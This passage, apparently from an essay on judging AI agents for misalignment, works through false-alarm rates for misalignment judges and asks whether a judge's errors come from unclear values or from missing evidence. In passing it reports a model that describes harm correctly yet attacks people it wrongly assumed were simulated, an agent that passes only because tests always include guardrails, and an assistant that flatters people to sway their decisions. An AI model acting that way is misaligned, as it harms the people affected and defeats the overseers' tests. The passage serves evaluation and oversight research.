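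A judge who read only the model's answers would have found nothing wrong with its view of harm. In Brown and colleagues' terms, good answers to preference queries did not predict good answers to action queries.

It is less clear what the gap shows about the model's values. The model may give little weight to the harm it describes, or it may recognize the harm when asked but stop taking it into account while working. The second explanation is plausible because Järviniemi and colleagues report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. People show similar gaps, as when someone sincerely says that smoking is dangerous but keeps smoking. The attacks matter more than the explanation when deciding whether to use the model, but a developer trying to repair it would need to know whether to change what it values or how it decides what is real.

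### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a judge catches 80% of misaligned agents and wrongly flags 20% of aligned ones. This is far better than people do at detecting lies. If 1% of agents are misaligned, 10,000 agents would give these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Aligned agents | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

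Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. The judge has the same error rate for aligned and misaligned agents, but aligned agents are 99 times as common, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

The judge's alarms are still informative. An agent she flags is about four times as likely to be misaligned as one picked at random, and an agent she passes is about a quarter as likely. How useful this is depends on how common misalignment was to begin with.

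| Share of agents misaligned | Chance of misalignment after an alarm | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

When misalignment is rare, reducing false alarms is the quickest way to make alarms more trustworthy. If 1% of agents were misaligned and the judge caught all of them but still flagged 20% of aligned agents, only 4.8% of her alarms would be correct. If she still caught 80% of misaligned agents but flagged only 2% of aligned ones, 29% of her alarms would be correct.

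Rejecting an agent only when several judges flag it reduces false alarms. If three such judges made independent errors and all three had to flag an agent, 39% of rejections would be correct, but 49% of misaligned agents would get through. It would usually be better to investigate further when any one judge flags an agent, ideally with a different kind of evidence.

Nobody knows what share of agents are misaligned, and millions of people may use copies of the same model. For a single model, the 1% has to represent how likely the tester thinks misalignment is before the test. An alarm that implies only a 4% chance of misalignment is still worth acting on, because that chance could easily justify delaying a widely used model by several weeks.

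### Unclear values or missing evidence

Stating a judge's values better would prevent only some of her wrong verdicts about an agent. It would prevent those she would correct if she reread the same record of the agent's behavior with a complete and correct list of her values. In these cases, the problem was in how the test took account of her values. If she would still be wrong, she needs to know more about the agent.

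| Mistake | Would the list fix it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric has no item about praise that pressures people | Yes | Adding the item |
| An agent fails over a trade-off that the judge misstated | Yes | Correcting the trade-off |
| A judge accepts a wrong answer with a convincing argument | No | Time and a way to check the facts |
| An agent passes because the test always has guardrails | No | Tests without guardrails |
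| A model describes harm correctly and then causes it | No | Records of what it does |

In the lava simulation, the agent had to stay out of the lava, and in Wen and colleagues' study, the answer or program had to be correct. Both standards were very clear, so a judge who could state her values fully would have had the same trouble as one who could not.

More evidence about the agent cannot settle what the judge values. If she does not know how firmly an assistant should recommend unpaid leave, she will learn exactly how firm it is by reading another thousand replies, but she may be just as unsure whether that is too firm.

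The two problems are connected because a judge who understands her values better can look for more useful evidence. Once the woman realizes that she objects to praise that puts pressure on a decision, she can ask to see conversations in which flattery would be an easy way to change someone's mind. An assistant that avoids flattery only when it has nothing to gain would be much more likely to flatter someone in those conversations than in forty ordinary ones.
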